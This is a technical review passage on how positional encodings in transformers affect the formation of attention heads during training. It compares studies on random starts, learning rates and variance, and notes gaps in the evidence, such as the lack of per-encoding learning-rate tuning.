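In practice, gradient descent takes finite steps, so the conserved quantities drift. The upper bound on this drift grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the bound for the same number of steps. Tran and colleagues saw drift consistent with this in experiments at three learning rates, with ten random starts per setting. They did not test at what learning rate training diverges. They tested rotary encoding in language models and absolute encoding in image models, so their results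 can't be used to compare the two encodings.

A model's token vectors can grow from layer to layer even if its training was perfectly stable. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, found that rotary encoding makes token vectors more likely to grow without limit, while absolute encoding has little effect. In their equations, time stands for depth in a network whose weights no longer change, so this result does not describe growth during training.

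### Formation time, random starts and learning rates

The most direct way to compare encodings would be to train the same model with each one and count the steps until a fixed-offset head forms. No study that does this has come to light. The closest comparisons are these:

| Study | Encodings compared | Random starts | Learning rates in the comparison | Timing of head formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
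| Singh and colleagues | Rotary, learned absolute | 8 | 1 | Rotary only |
| Han and colleagues | Five | 5 | 1 | None |
| Gu and colleagues | Six | 5 | 1 | None, only accuracy curves |

In Singh and colleagues' rotary head, the shared key direction was mostly in place after 200 of 4,000 steps. They did not report a matching measurement for the absolute head. The rotary solution also varied little when they changed the width, vocabulary, training lengths or sharpness of the softmax, with the average key accounting for 72% to 86% of the keys' mean squared length. They ran each setting only once and did not vary the learning rate.

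Urrutia and colleagues followed positional heads through training in their 12-layer rotary model, which has one head per layer. Answers in their look-back task can take up to four jumps. The model learned one-jump problems first, then two-, three- and four-jump problems, as positional heads appeared one after another. In a version where the model followed matching letters instead, it learned all four kinds at nearly the same time. How quickly positional heads form can therefore depend on how many the task needs in sequence, but the experiment did not include other encodings.

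*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports how many induction heads GPT-2 small developed when trained on Wikipedia text with different strengths of positional encoding. The model developed 6 with no encoding, then 25, 20, 15 and 13 as the strength rose to double the normal level. This suggests that some positional signal helps but that strengthening it further does not produce more heads, though the average induction score kept rising. These counts do not show when the heads formed.

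Evidence on how training varies between random starts is just as indirect. Gu and colleagues state only that the variance across their five starts was below 5%. Singh and colleagues tested a head with absolute positional encoding on sequences longer than those used in training. The position it attended to had a standard deviation across starts of 1.7 positions without weight decay and 0.5 with the strongest weight decay. These figures describe how the head fails on unseen positions, so they don't show how reliably it learns the task.

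In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), accuracy on longer sequences had a standard deviation of 10.0 points without positional encoding, compared with 2.8 and 5.1 points with two periodic encodings. However, the model is recurrent, and each standard deviation comes from only three runs. If the true spreads were equal, a difference as large as that between 10.0 and 2.8 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

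The largest gap in the evidence is how sensitive each encoding is to the learning rate. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) also uses one learning rate, 0.0003, for its rotary, ALiBi and unencoded models. Different encodings produce gradients of different sizes, so a single learning rate may be close to ideal for one encoding and far too low for another. A model could then train faster because the learning rate suits it better, rather than because its encoding makes the head easier to learn. Tuning the learning rate separately for each encoding would distinguish these two explanations.
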